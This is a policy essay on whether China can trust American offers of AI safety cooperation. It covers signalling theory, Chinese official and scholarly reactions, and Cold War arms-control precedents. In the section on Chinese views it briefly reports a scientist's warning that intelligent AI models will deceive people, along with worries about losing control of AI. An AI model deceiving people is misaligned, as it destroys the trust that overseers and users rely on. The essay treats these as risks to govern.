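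The same goes for speeches. If every American government would promise to win the AI race, then hearing the promise again should not change Beijing's opinion of a particular offer. So Washington has to disprove only the suspicion that this offer serves the goal of dominance by holding China back. It does not have to disprove the goal itself, which would be impossible given how often its officials repeat it.

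It is often hard to tell which aim is behind a competitive act. Yoder gives the example of China's claims in the South China Sea, which could be about natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping or national identity. The United States would mind some of these motives much more than others, and China has an incentive to claim a harmless one whether or not it is true. American chip curbs are similarly ambiguous because they could be aimed at China's military or its economy, and Beijing has good reason to discount what Washington says about them.

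A rival's competitive behaviour can also be a poor guide to its wider aims. In the late 19th century the United States had several disputes with Britain in the Western Hemisphere, over matters Americans cared about far more than the British did. As American power grew, these disputes were settled in America's favour, and the two countries turned out to want much the same things elsewhere. Yoder concludes that the earlier American behaviour had not reliably shown how compatible the two countries were on the issues that mattered most to Britain.

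The argument fails if Beijing thinks that dominance includes using safety rules to hold China back. "Washington wants dominance" and "this offer is a trick" then become almost the same hypothesis, so every sign of the first is evidence for the second. In the example, Beijing might decide that only 20 percent of sincere governments would impose chip curbs, because a government that truly wanted cooperation would not try to hold China back by other means. The curbs would then lower its confidence that the offer is sincere from 60 percent to 25 percent, rather than to 54 percent.

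Beijing would also start with more doubt, since hardly any government that sought dominance could be sincere. If it initially put the chance of sincerity at 2 percent, the costly offer would raise that only to about 11 percent.

How far Chinese officials think this way is an empirical question, but American officials influence the answer. Each time one of them defends safety talks as a benefit of the American lead, or chip controls as protection against danger, the two hypotheses become harder to tell apart.

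### How much trust Beijing needs

China can accept an offer without being sure that it is sincere. Patell and Guest make a similar point about a more extreme case, in which other countries fear that the United States will use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Washington would only have to reassure those countries enough that they did not start a war to prevent it.

How much trust an ordinary offer requires depends on the stakes. Let *B* be what China gains by accepting a sincere offer and *L* what it loses by accepting an insincere one, both compared with refusing. If *p* is the probability that the offer is sincere, accepting brings an expected gain of *pB* and an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*. China should accept when the expected gain is larger, which happens when *p* is greater than *L* / (*B* + *L*).

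If the possible loss is three times the possible gain, China needs to be more than 75 percent sure that the United States will keep its word. A joint cap on the abilities of new models might fit this case, because if the United States cheated, Chinese companies would stand still while American ones pulled further ahead. For a less dangerous proposal, where the loss is only half the gain, 33 percent is enough. Beijing was 54 percent sure after the chip curbs and the offer that required a US sacrifice, so it should turn down the cap and accept the less dangerous proposal, even though both came from the same government in the same week.

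A carve-out helps by excluding the subjects on which China could be badly hurt, which lowers the amount of trust required without making Washington more trustworthy. If the possible loss is small enough, even cheap talk is sufficient. The free offer left Beijing 22 percent sure, so it should still accept anything whose possible loss is less than about 28 percent of the possible gain, which presumably includes an exchange of emergency telephone numbers.

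Shrinking a proposal reduces the harm if the rival is deceptive, but it can also reduce the gain if the rival cooperates, and the threshold for accepting an offer depends on the ratio between the two. A warning line that neither government intends to use does no harm but also no good, so it is no easier to justify than a bigger agreement with the same ratio. The most promising proposals are ones where deception would do little harm and cooperation would prevent something terrible.

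Checks can reduce the loss too. If China could discover within weeks that the United States was breaking an agreement, it could stop complying before it fell far behind. Starting with a small agreement also limits the loss, and may build trust for later ones. Kydd, whom Yoder quotes, imagines two countries that begin with a trade treaty and move on to a security treaty once the first has reassured them. Yoder doubts that trust carries over so easily, because two governments can agree on one subject and clash on another. Five years of faithfully reporting AI accidents would show that an American government cared about accidents, but not that it would keep to a cap on its best models.

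The formula gives equal weight to gains and losses of the same size. Officials who would lose their jobs over a bad deal, but get little credit for a good one, will demand more certainty than it implies. The formula also applies to both sides, and Washington has to ask how much it would lose if China used the talks mainly to catch up.

### Promises that pay for themselves

Some promises are believable whatever kind of government makes them, because keeping them is in that government's interest. Patell and Guest note that in game theory, a commitment is credible if carrying it out would be rational when the time comes. A government making such a promise does not have to sacrifice anything to prove its good faith.

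Suppose the United States promises to warn China if it learns that someone has used AI to make a dangerous virus. Even an administration that wanted China to fail would have strong reasons to keep that promise, because the virus could reach American cities, and Chinese laboratories and border controls could help stop it.

In the earlier example, Beijing was 22 percent sure of American sincerity after the free offer, far below the 75 percent that a risky agreement requires. But if 70 percent of insincere governments would keep the promise anyway because it suited them, the chance that the United States would keep it is about 77 percent. Beijing could then accept without becoming any surer of American sincerity, because it needs to estimate only whether Washington will keep the promise, whatever the reason.

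Self-interest is a weaker guarantee of other promises. If an American model found a flaw in software that Chinese banks use, Washington would want it fixed because American banks might use the same software. But its spies might prefer that Chinese banks not learn of the flaw. A promise to hold back a powerful new model is weaker still, because the reward for breaking it could be enormous. Beijing has to judge whether the United States would still want to keep each promise when the time came.

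Talk alone becomes more useful where interests do overlap. Patell and Guest suggest that diplomats can draw attention to shared benefits, such as faster progress against disease. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, shows more generally that cheap talk between adversaries can change what they believe about each other's intentions. In his model, a country that feels threatened can arm, look for allies or strike first, as well as stand firm or back down.

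Yoder describes another model of Trager's, in which two countries bargain over two issues at once. A country that says it cares more about one issue gives up its chance of winning the other, which makes the statement believable. Yoder thinks this works for threats but not for reassurance, because a government with hostile aims wants to hide what it cares about most. Even so, American officials could use the same idea when presenting an offer. An official who openly says that the United States will keep competing over chips, and wants help only with epidemics and runaway systems, gives up the chance to pass as a friend. Chinese officials may find such a statement easier to believe than a declaration of general goodwill.

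### Why good signals can still fail

The theory assumes that the receiver can see what the sender gives up or risks by sending a signal. Jervis observes in *Deterrence and Perception* (1983) that leaders usually think their own intentions are obvious, especially when they are not planning to expand, so they rarely consider how an adversary sees their actions. During a dispute with Japan in 1907 and 1908, President Theodore Roosevelt made the situation sound tense so that Britain would restrain the Japanese. British officials instead decided that Washington needed a warning, and became less willing to help.

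An American concession on AI could go wrong in a similar way. If Kahl is right that selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China served American interests, a Chinese official has little reason to see permission for the sales as a sacrifice, though some American officials may regard it as generous.

Private companies complicate matters further. CSET points out that they may weigh costs differently from governments, and that their interests can conflict with those of their home country. Chinese observers may not distinguish between the two. Patell and Guest cite research showing that, after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military analysts consistently linked the company's abilities to the power of the American state. They might also take Anthropic's refusal to share Mythos for government policy, even if officials had played no part in it.

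Governments also change, so Beijing may correctly judge that one president is sincere and still not know whether the next will be. Jervis asked whether a reputation belongs to a leader, a regime or a whole country, and found no good theory or evidence to settle it. Fearon, whom Yoder quotes, thinks that tying hands works better in a short crisis than over many years, because a commitment binds later leaders less firmly. Chinese officials have a recent example of how little one administration can bind another, since Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety.

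More seriously, an insincere government may be willing to wait. Yoder explains that in the early 2000s China found it very hard to reassure the United States, because even a hostile China would have behaved well while it was growing stronger. Patell and Guest apply the same reasoning to American AI. If the United States expected AI to give it overwhelming power, a government with aggressive plans would give up almost anything beforehand to keep its rivals calm. In the earlier example, 10 percent of insincere governments were willing to make the offer. If the expected power were great enough that 50 percent would make it, the offer would raise Beijing's belief to only 23 percent, slightly more than a speech would.

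This makes talk of winning the race outright more harmful than talk of leading it. The more convinced Chinese officials are that the United States expects a final victory, the less any sacrifice it makes before then can show that its offer is sincere. Patell and Guest consider technical guarantees that would still hold after a US victory, such as AI systems that refuse to help attack other countries. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and China would find it extremely hard to confirm that no models without this restriction existed.

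Patell and Guest also give reasons to think the problem is smaller in practice. Other governments can't be sure that AI will bring such power, or that the United States will get it first, and they may expect to catch up later. A promise then has to last only until the balance changes. Regular meetings can also give each side a chance to notice if the other's aims are shifting. The problem hardly affects a promise to report accidents, which is useful immediately and doesn't depend on how the United States would behave if it won.

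Finally, people discount evidence that conflicts with what they already believe. Jervis cited psychologists' findings that images change slowly despite contrary information, and inferred that a country can't repair a bad reputation with statements or symbolic gestures. He had in mind a reputation for weakness, though, and admitted that the idea still lacked empirical evidence. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) later used 30,000 documents to examine how American and British leaders and intelligence services judged their adversaries. She found strong support for "selective attention", her term for the way observers pick out different evidence depending on their own expectations and their organisation's concerns. An offer that impressed Xi at a summit might therefore leave China's security services unconvinced.

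In the example, a sincere government was six times as likely as an insincere one to make the offer, which required a sacrifice. If suspicious officials treated it as only twice as likely, their belief that the government was sincere would rise from 20 percent to 33 instead of 60. If they then counted the chip curbs fully as evidence of insincerity, it would fall to 28 percent, too low even for a proposal whose possible loss was half its gain. Washington could offer a bigger sacrifice, but it would be quicker to propose something China can accept even if it still distrusts the United States.

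## How Chinese officials and scholars read American offers

Chinese officials seldom criticize the US goal of leading in AI. They object much more strongly when the United States stops China from buying chips, selling its models or helping to write AI rules. Many Chinese scholars suspect that American risk-reduction offers are another way to hold China back, but some of these scholars still want Beijing to accept the narrower offers.

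### Official replies to the dominance goal

The day after Trump unveiled the Action Plan, a reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about the plan's aim of American dominance. Guo replied that countries should emphasise sharing the benefits of AI rather than "confrontation and competition". He did not mention containment or criticise the plan directly, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on July 24, 2025*.

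Two days later China issued its own *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). Most of its 13 points are about spreading AI, such as through open-source software and help for poorer countries. The tenth, on safety, covers risk assessments, a system for testing models, shared information about threats and emergency responses. American officials have since offered to discuss some of these with China. But in the second point China asks governments to "reduce and remove technology barriers", and in the eleventh it names the United Nations as the main channel. Beijing therefore presents safety and access to technology as parts of one programme, whereas MacCarthy and Schonander's carve-out would separate them.

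Xi (2026) combined them too in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, his speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. He called for laws, monitoring and early warning to keep AI "always under human control", and for measures to "forestall loss of control". Right after the remark about human control, he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a charge that Chinese officials often make against American export controls. Roytburg reported that Xi repeated the line about human control in September, standing next to Trump at the White House.

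The day before the Shanghai speech, China's state broadcaster asked another spokesman, Lin Jian, about claims that China was using the conference to seek dominance. Lin said that China opposed "technological blockade" and was ready to share its experience. He did not say whether China hoped to come first. When asked later about China's role in Asia, he said that it "never pursues hegemony" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026*). Chinese officials seem to accept a country being ahead, but not its using that lead to keep others behind.

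State media are more hostile to the US goal of AI dominance itself. Science and Technology Daily's *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?* (2026) responded to Bessent's remark that China getting ahead was the "biggest risk" on AI by arguing that such statements were meant to "demonize" Chinese AI and justify containing it. Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, gave People's Daily Online (2026) a fuller version of the argument. Li said that the US government sees leadership in AI as central to its leadership of the world, and that because blocking trade and research is hard to defend, some Americans portray Chinese AI as a security threat to make containment look necessary.

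Anyone who accepts Li's argument has reason to distrust American warnings about dangerous AI and is close to believing that a country seeking dominance can't make a sincere offer. But Li also recommends deeper exchanges with the United States. The same article blames the hostility on "some US institutions, technology companies and political figures" and praises what Trump and Xi agreed in May. By not blaming Trump, Chinese media can attack American policy without attacking the talks.

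### The American acts that China cites

Chinese officials use their harshest language about particular measures. In April 2026 Guo called American accusations that China had taken AI laboratories' intellectual property "utterly groundless" (Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion*, 2026). By July senior American officials were talking about sanctions over distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The Commerce Ministry called the threats "a typical form of AI hegemony" and said many American companies had distilled Chinese models (Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms*, 2026). In October the ministry protested again when the US government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026).

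The next dispute began in November, when the United States tightened its chip export rules. Guo called this economic coercion and said it ran counter to what the two sides had agreed (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). McGuire and others in Washington want to keep chip controls out of the AI talks, but both Chinese ministries treated the new rule as a departure from the understanding between Trump and Xi. Neither ministry threatened in its published remarks to leave the talks, though, and in July the Commerce Ministry had ended its complaint about sanctions by asking for more dialogue on AI.

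Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, traces the restrictions to Trump's first term, when the US government put the telecoms company Huawei on its Entity List. American firms need a licence to supply companies on that list. In Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Cai describes how Biden then moved from restricting individual firms to restricting everything China needs to build advanced models. Biden's officials called this a "small yard, high fence", meaning tight controls on a few technologies, but Cai notes that the range of controlled technologies kept growing. Cai thinks Trump's second administration also wants the rest of the world to adopt American AI, and cites the Action Plan's programme for exporting complete packages of American technology.

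Cai finds that all three administrations regarded China as America's main competitor in AI. Chinese officials who agree should not be surprised by new curbs, but their complaint in November suggests they had expected some restraint after the presidents' meetings.

China also complains of exclusion. In November 2024, six months after the Geneva talks, the United States gathered the world's AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, by a participant in unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts, cites the meeting as one sign that official contact had stalled.

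### Why a safety offer looks suspicious

Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has written several papers on the lack of trust between China and the United States. Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, reports a widespread belief in China that American talk of security hides an intent to contain China's development. Both sides therefore judge any proposal first by whether it would help the other. Xiao thinks they already agree about many of the dangers, but that neither is confident the other will act with restraint.

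Xiao also writes that Western governments tend to think rules and transparency can build trust gradually, whereas Chinese officials more often want trust first and see formal cooperation without it as too risky. If Xiao is right, Chinese officials may resist even the small initial agreement that Kydd suggests as a way to build trust.

Geopolitechs reported more specific doubts from Chinese experts. Some asked why a country without a federal AI law should lead the conversation on AI safety. The Americans answered that California has its own AI law and that existing consumer protection rules already apply. Other Chinese observers thought the United States asks for guardrails when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large.

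This is almost the reverse of Bessent's explanation, in which a comfortable lead makes talks possible. The timing in 2026 gives the Chinese explanation some support. When the two governments agreed to talk in May, CAISI had reportedly just estimated that the newest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was about eight months behind the best American ones. But the Biden administration also sought talks in 2023, when the gap was wider, and alarm over Mythos alone could explain the American interest in 2026.

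The same author suggests that even if Washington introduced tests for powerful models purely for safety, it would want China to adopt similar ones so that American companies were not the only ones to slow down.

Thorough joint testing of a model requires access to its code, its training data and its weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. Some Chinese experts worry that American testers would use that access to collect intelligence on Chinese companies and perhaps on government data. Testing without that access would expose less, but it would also make it harder to check whether either side was keeping its promises.

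Many Chinese observers also doubt that American promises last, because Congress or a later president could abandon an agreement after China had made real concessions. Some analysts also fear that a future administration would use the agreement to accuse China of hiding things or breaking the rules. In their view, accepting an American offer could leave China more exposed than refusing it, even if the administration that made the offer was honest.

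### The offers that Chinese scholars would accept

Despite these doubts, Xiao does not want China to wait for trust. *Beyond the AI Race* points out that one government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system in the other country for a deliberate attack, and that distrust makes this mistake more likely. That makes distrust a reason to set up a warning line. Xiao wants to separate "the governance of risks from the competition over capabilities", which is close to the American idea of a carve-out.

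Xiao (2026) argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the best place to start is preventing terrorists and criminals from using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Xiao adds that the two governments could also agree which kinds of infrastructure should be off limits to AI-assisted attack, compare their methods of testing models, and name officials for each side to contact in an emergency. The last item closely resembles the American proposal for an incident channel, which Bessent disclosed three weeks after Xiao published this list.

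Xiao's political conditions are modest. Xiao says the United States should avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue, and both sides should talk less about rivalry, but does not ask Washington to lift its existing chip controls. The United States would give up little by agreeing to the request about timing, but it announced its November chip rule in the same month that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Xiao also criticises Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda for the talks, which left the Americans to propose most of the topics.

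Cai would have China and the United States cooperate on dangers that cross borders, that no country can manage alone, and that they can address without either side exposing its most sensitive technology. That rules out cooperation on advanced chips, training data or the core abilities of models. Cai would let the two sides compare ways of testing whether a model makes biological weapons easier to build, but not exchange sensitive biological data. The two sides could also promise not to use AI to attack hospitals, power grids or nuclear facilities.

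Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's, proposes building on the statement that Biden and Xi made in Lima about human control over nuclear weapons. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), Sun suggests persuading Britain, France and Russia to make the same promise. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, and suggests that experts identify which steps in those systems are too dangerous to automate. Trump's wish to be seen as a peacemaker could help.

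These scholars are probably friendlier to American proposals than most Chinese officials are. Since 2019, their centre has held 14 rounds of talks on AI with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, so they know the Americans and have reason to want the contacts to continue. Their proposals are better evidence of what Beijing might be persuaded to accept than of what it already wants.

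### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile built its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement there on 16 July 2026 to establish it. China's State Council named Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders, and said that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended. DW reported that Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and ten African countries also signed. Five more governments, including Iran and Vietnam, joined them two weeks later, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

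Xi presented WAICO as a response to developing countries' demands. In the same speech he promised them 5,000 places on AI courses over five years, and offered 30 countries a Chinese system for forecasting dangerous weather. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, sees WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States over AI rules and to get poorer countries using Chinese technology. She points out that China's earlier attempts to found such bodies have not been particularly successful, but thinks this offer is more attractive than most.

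Pakistan raised the argument about access at the UN Security Council in September. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said that countries must not let safety measures turn into "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as a thinly veiled criticism of American chip controls, or of rules that would favour a few leading models over open-source ones. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports Dar as saying that if a few countries set the pace of advanced AI while restrictions held others back, existing inequalities would get worse and a safety agenda could turn into a strategy of exclusion.

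Dar's warning that decisions about uncontrolled AI "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals" applies to Beijing as well as Washington. If China and the United States jointly limited the most powerful models, other WAICO members could accuse China of the gatekeeping it objects to. According to Geopolitechs, Chinese analysts similarly feared that a two-country arrangement would weaken China's claim to speak for the developing world.

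A joint limit would therefore hurt Beijing diplomatically in a way that a warning line would not. Dar himself asked for practical tools to reduce mistrust and prevent accidental escalation. An incident channel is one such tool, and it would not deny anyone technology.

### Evidence that China would act on catastrophic risks

In July 2026, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that works on the dangers of superhuman AI, collected encouraging Chinese statements in a three-page memo, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*. The memo quotes a 2023 speech in which China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that humans must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". It also quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who in 2025 compared reckless competition over AI to a "gray rhino", an obvious and serious danger that people ignore.

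Some of the most alarming warnings come from scientists. Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction. Andrew Yao, one of China's most prominent computer scientists, has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people.

MIRI gathered only favourable statements, so its memo cannot show how common these views are in the Chinese government or what China would give up to act on them. The memo also mentions that China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety with the United States and others in 2023 and made the nuclear statement a year later. Neither required China to change any publicly known plans.

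In 2025 China also launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as a counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw it as part of China's shift towards talking more concretely about catastrophic risks and the need for countries to coordinate. The association's leaders include Yao and Yi Zeng, so scientists who take extreme risks seriously now have a recognised platform.

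Xi's own language has changed too. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, says the Shanghai speech contains his first known mention of losing control of AI in particular. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group adds that safety used to come near the bottom of Chinese leaders' speeches. But Lu notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models and focuses on the safety of the products companies build with them.

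### The sceptics' case

China also wants to lead in AI, and in 2017 its government published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. MIRI cites the plan as early evidence that China was willing to cooperate. A government can want both to lead and to cooperate, as Washington does, so the plan does not prove that Chinese talk of safety is insincere. But it makes it hard to believe the suggestion in many official Chinese statements that only the United States is racing.

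Looking responsible also helps China diplomatically. Roytburg observes that Xi's line about human control echoed speakers at the Security Council a day earlier, which let Beijing appear as the responsible party while Trump rejected global rules. Lu thinks Chinese leaders have a growing incentive to show concern about safety as their companies catch up, especially in countries where they hope to win customers. China might therefore have given much the same speeches even if its government cared only about its image and exports.

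American sceptics can add that China may use the talks to ask for chips. Looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests when he visited Washington in September, according to Roytburg, and the Chinese delegation had complained about American restrictions in Geneva two years earlier. But China agreed to the incident channel while the controls remained in place, so although it evidently wants the chips, it has not so far made them a condition of exchanging warnings. It might well make them a condition of a more demanding agreement.

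The two sides may also use the same words to mean different things. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cautions against assuming that Chinese and Western views of AI safety are converging, and calls a safety pledge by leading Chinese AI companies an example of "imagined convergence". Arcesati points out that when Chinese officials call AI "controllable", they may mean that the party can control it politically, that it is secure against hackers, or that China does not depend on foreigners for it. The two governments could promise to keep AI under human control and then disagree about what they had promised. An incident channel could have the same problem unless they first agree on what counts as an incident.

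### What public statements reveal

A speech by a Chinese leader is good evidence of official policy, since lower officials and companies will take guidance from it, but much weaker evidence of what the leader privately fears. Xi addressed his Shanghai speech to foreign governments as well as his own officials. Arcesati notes that in January 2026 Xi also raised the alarm about loss of control over future technologies in general, in a less public setting, a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership. A warning to colleagues is harder to dismiss as diplomacy, although outsiders see only official summaries of such meetings.

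Scholars can speak more freely than officials, within limits. The essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* accepts that prominent experts sometimes repeat a message the authorities have given them. But when the leadership has not settled on a position, experts have considerable room to choose what they say, so their statements are some evidence of what they think. By that reasoning, Yi Zeng's 2023 warning of extinction reveals more about his views than a similar warning would now, because Xi has since made loss of control an approved subject. The essay also suggests that some experts may speak about AI safety partly to join an international circle of far-sighted scientists.

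Geopolitechs reports that in private conversations, Chinese policymakers and people in the industry were concerned mainly with chip restrictions, content rules and copyright, while the Americans wanted to discuss catastrophic risks. This is one participant's impression from before Xi's speech, but it suggests that official statements may exaggerate how much the people who would carry out an agreement worry about catastrophic risks.

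China's treatment of open-source models would be a better test than more speeches. Free distribution has won Chinese companies users around the world, so holding back a dangerous model would be a credible signal because it would mean giving up some of that reach. In Shanghai, Xi again encouraged open source, though Schaefer expects stricter testing and tighter rules on what companies can release. Media reports in the summer of 2026 suggested that China might restrict foreign access to some models. Arcesati could not tell whether the reason was fear of what the models might do or a wish to stop Chinese technology from leaking abroad.

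## Cold War offers made by a country seeking superiority

Outsiders can rarely learn what Chinese leaders say in private about American offers, but historians have many of the cables and minutes from the Cold War. These records show how the Soviet Union judged American offers to reduce nuclear dangers when the United States was ahead or trying to get ahead. Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946 and Ronald Reagan's promise to share missile defences. It accepted a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963 and two agreements on accidents in the early 1970s.

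### The Baruch Plan

CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* estimates that the United States had 11 atomic bombs in 1946. The Soviet Union had none until 1949. On 14 June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to a new United Nations commission that an international authority should control atomic energy. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, each only after a further stage of international control was working. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that Moscow wanted a ban on the bomb before anything else.

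Under the plan, the United States would eventually have given up its monopoly, a major concession, but only after the Soviet Union had opened itself to inspectors and stopped work on its own bomb. If the process had broken down halfway, only the United States would have had the weapons and the knowledge to make more.

Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, told the UN General Assembly in October that the plan was meant to keep the American monopoly. He warned that other countries might answer atomic bombs with atomic bombs "and perhaps something else". The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses Stalin's papers to show that his government also worried about looking unreasonable. A scientific adviser complained that Soviet diplomats seemed to oppose inspection altogether. Within a month, Stalin approved a Soviet proposal for permanent international control with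 its own inspection bodies.

Stalin probably did not mean to let those inspectors stop him. He had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow was not interested in the American proposals, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history. In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then prevented the UN from adopting the plan.

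Historians can't be sure that the offer failed because of its terms. Andrei Gromyko, who had represented the Soviet Union in the talks, said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and understood that Truman would not give up his. A fairer offer might have failed too. American leaders remembered the episode differently. In 1986, Reagan cited it to Mikhail Gorbachev as proof of good intentions, saying that the United States "could have dictated to the whole world, but we didn't".

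### Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests

By 1963 the United States had 28,133 nuclear warheads, according to NNSA, the agency that maintains them. The Soviet Union had about 4,238 by CNDP's count, so the American lead was more than six to one. That lead mattered less than the ratio suggests, because a few thousand warheads could destroy either country. In his *American University Commencement* speech of June 1963, Kennedy said that a total war would destroy everything both countries had built, and do so within 24 hours. Eight months earlier, the Cuban Missile Crisis had brought them close to such a war.

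Kennedy announced in the speech that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". He gave up little by this, because he could resume if the Soviet Union tested and could keep testing underground in the meantime. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later pointed out that the United States had recently finished a large series of atmospheric tests and had no pressing need for another.

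The speech carried some political risk. One American newspaper called it an "appeasement cue", and an earlier halt to nuclear testing had ended badly. In 1958 Moscow had offered to stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American research institute CNA, recounts that the halt lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

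The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told an American diplomat that Kennedy's "Strategy of Peace" speech was the best by an American president since Roosevelt, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers JFK's Strategy of Peace Speech*. The Soviet government also stopped jamming American radio so that its citizens could hear the speech, and its main newspapers printed the full text. It stopped nuclear testing without announcing it. Within ten days of the speech, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline between Moscow and Washington. Matthew Bunn of Harvard adds in *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* (2023) that Kennedy's staff had consulted Soviet officials informally before the speech.

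Kennedy complained in the speech about a recent Soviet text on military strategy, which accused American "imperialists" of trying "to achieve world domination". Less than two months later, the Soviet Union signed a treaty with the United States. Moscow was evidently willing to accept an offer from a country it accused of seeking domination.

The treaty became possible when the negotiators dropped underground tests from the ban, because these are difficult to tell from earthquakes without visiting the site. Moscow would allow at most two or three inspections a year, and Washington wanted more, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. In July Khrushchev signalled that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. The three powers began negotiating in Moscow on 15 July and signed the treaty 21 days later, according to ADST's *Negotiating Limited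 Test Ban Treaty* (2016). The limited ban needed no inspectors, because an explosion in the open air scatters radioactive debris that other countries can detect.

The treaty left the Soviet Union free to catch up. Khrushchev said at the time that it did "not mean an end of the arms race", according to press reports in Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev Sees Possible End to Cold War*. The American stockpile kept growing until 1967, when it reached 31,255 warheads, and the Soviet stockpile grew for much longer.

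### The Kennedy experiment and its critics

In his 1967 article "The Kennedy Experiment", Etzioni treated these events as a test of a psychological theory that small gestures by one side can lower hostility until serious negotiations become possible. The psychologist Charles Osgood had worked out such a strategy. In it, a government takes a step that its rival will notice but that does not endanger its own security. It invites a response without demanding a particular one, and keeps taking small steps even if the rival does nothing at first. If the rival does something hostile, the government responds firmly but leaves room for more such steps.

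Etzioni thought the events of 1963 broadly supported the theory, although the exchange of gestures was slowing by autumn, partly because its speed had alarmed NATO allies and some Americans. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today* faults Etzioni for missing the steps that continued under President Johnson. Both countries announced cuts in military spending and in production of warhead material, without a treaty or inspections.

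Other writers give the gestures less credit. An essay in The New York Review of Books attributes the treaty largely to the shock of the Cuban crisis and to Khrushchev's desperation to escape the cost of the arms race. The historian Gordon Chang argued that Kennedy pursued the ban to divide the Soviet Union from China, though Wang (2020) notes that later historians have revised this view. If Khrushchev was already seeking relief from the arms race, Kennedy's speech may have affected the timing of the treaty more than the outcome.

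Bunn believes the method worked again in 1991, when President George H. W. Bush withdrew most American short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and Moscow made similar cuts. The American stockpile fell from 19,008 warheads to 13,708 in a year. But the Soviet Union was collapsing, so the episode is poor evidence of how a confident rival would respond.

China's reaction to the 1963 test ban treaty is more relevant. China did not yet have a bomb and needed tests to get one. Its government denounced the treaty as a fraud meant to protect the existing nuclear powers' monopoly, refused to sign, and tested its first bomb in October 1964. The treaty let the Soviet Union catch up but would have kept China from getting a bomb at all. Beijing's complaint was much the same as Molotov's about the Baruch Plan.

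### Accidents and collisions

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to guard against the accidental or unauthorised use of their nuclear weapons. Each promised to tell the other immediately about any unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion, and to give notice of any missile test that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

The US and Soviet navies had more frequent trouble, with ships bumping each other and planes flying dangerously close. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists, which follows arms control. The negotiations took only two sessions of nine days. Smith explains in *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that naval staffs kept to practical matters and avoided political attention.

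The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 required the U.S. and Soviet navies to avoid collisions, stay out of each other's formations and keep a safe distance when watching each other's ships. Crews could no longer simulate attacks or shine spotlights at the other side's bridge. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea* reports that the negotiators left out specific distances because they could not agree on how close was too close.

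Both agreements required very small concessions. The two navies gave up some freedom to harass each other, and both benefited immediately. The US Navy's Naval History and Heritage Command writes that each side recognised an unexpected incident at sea could lead to a global war.

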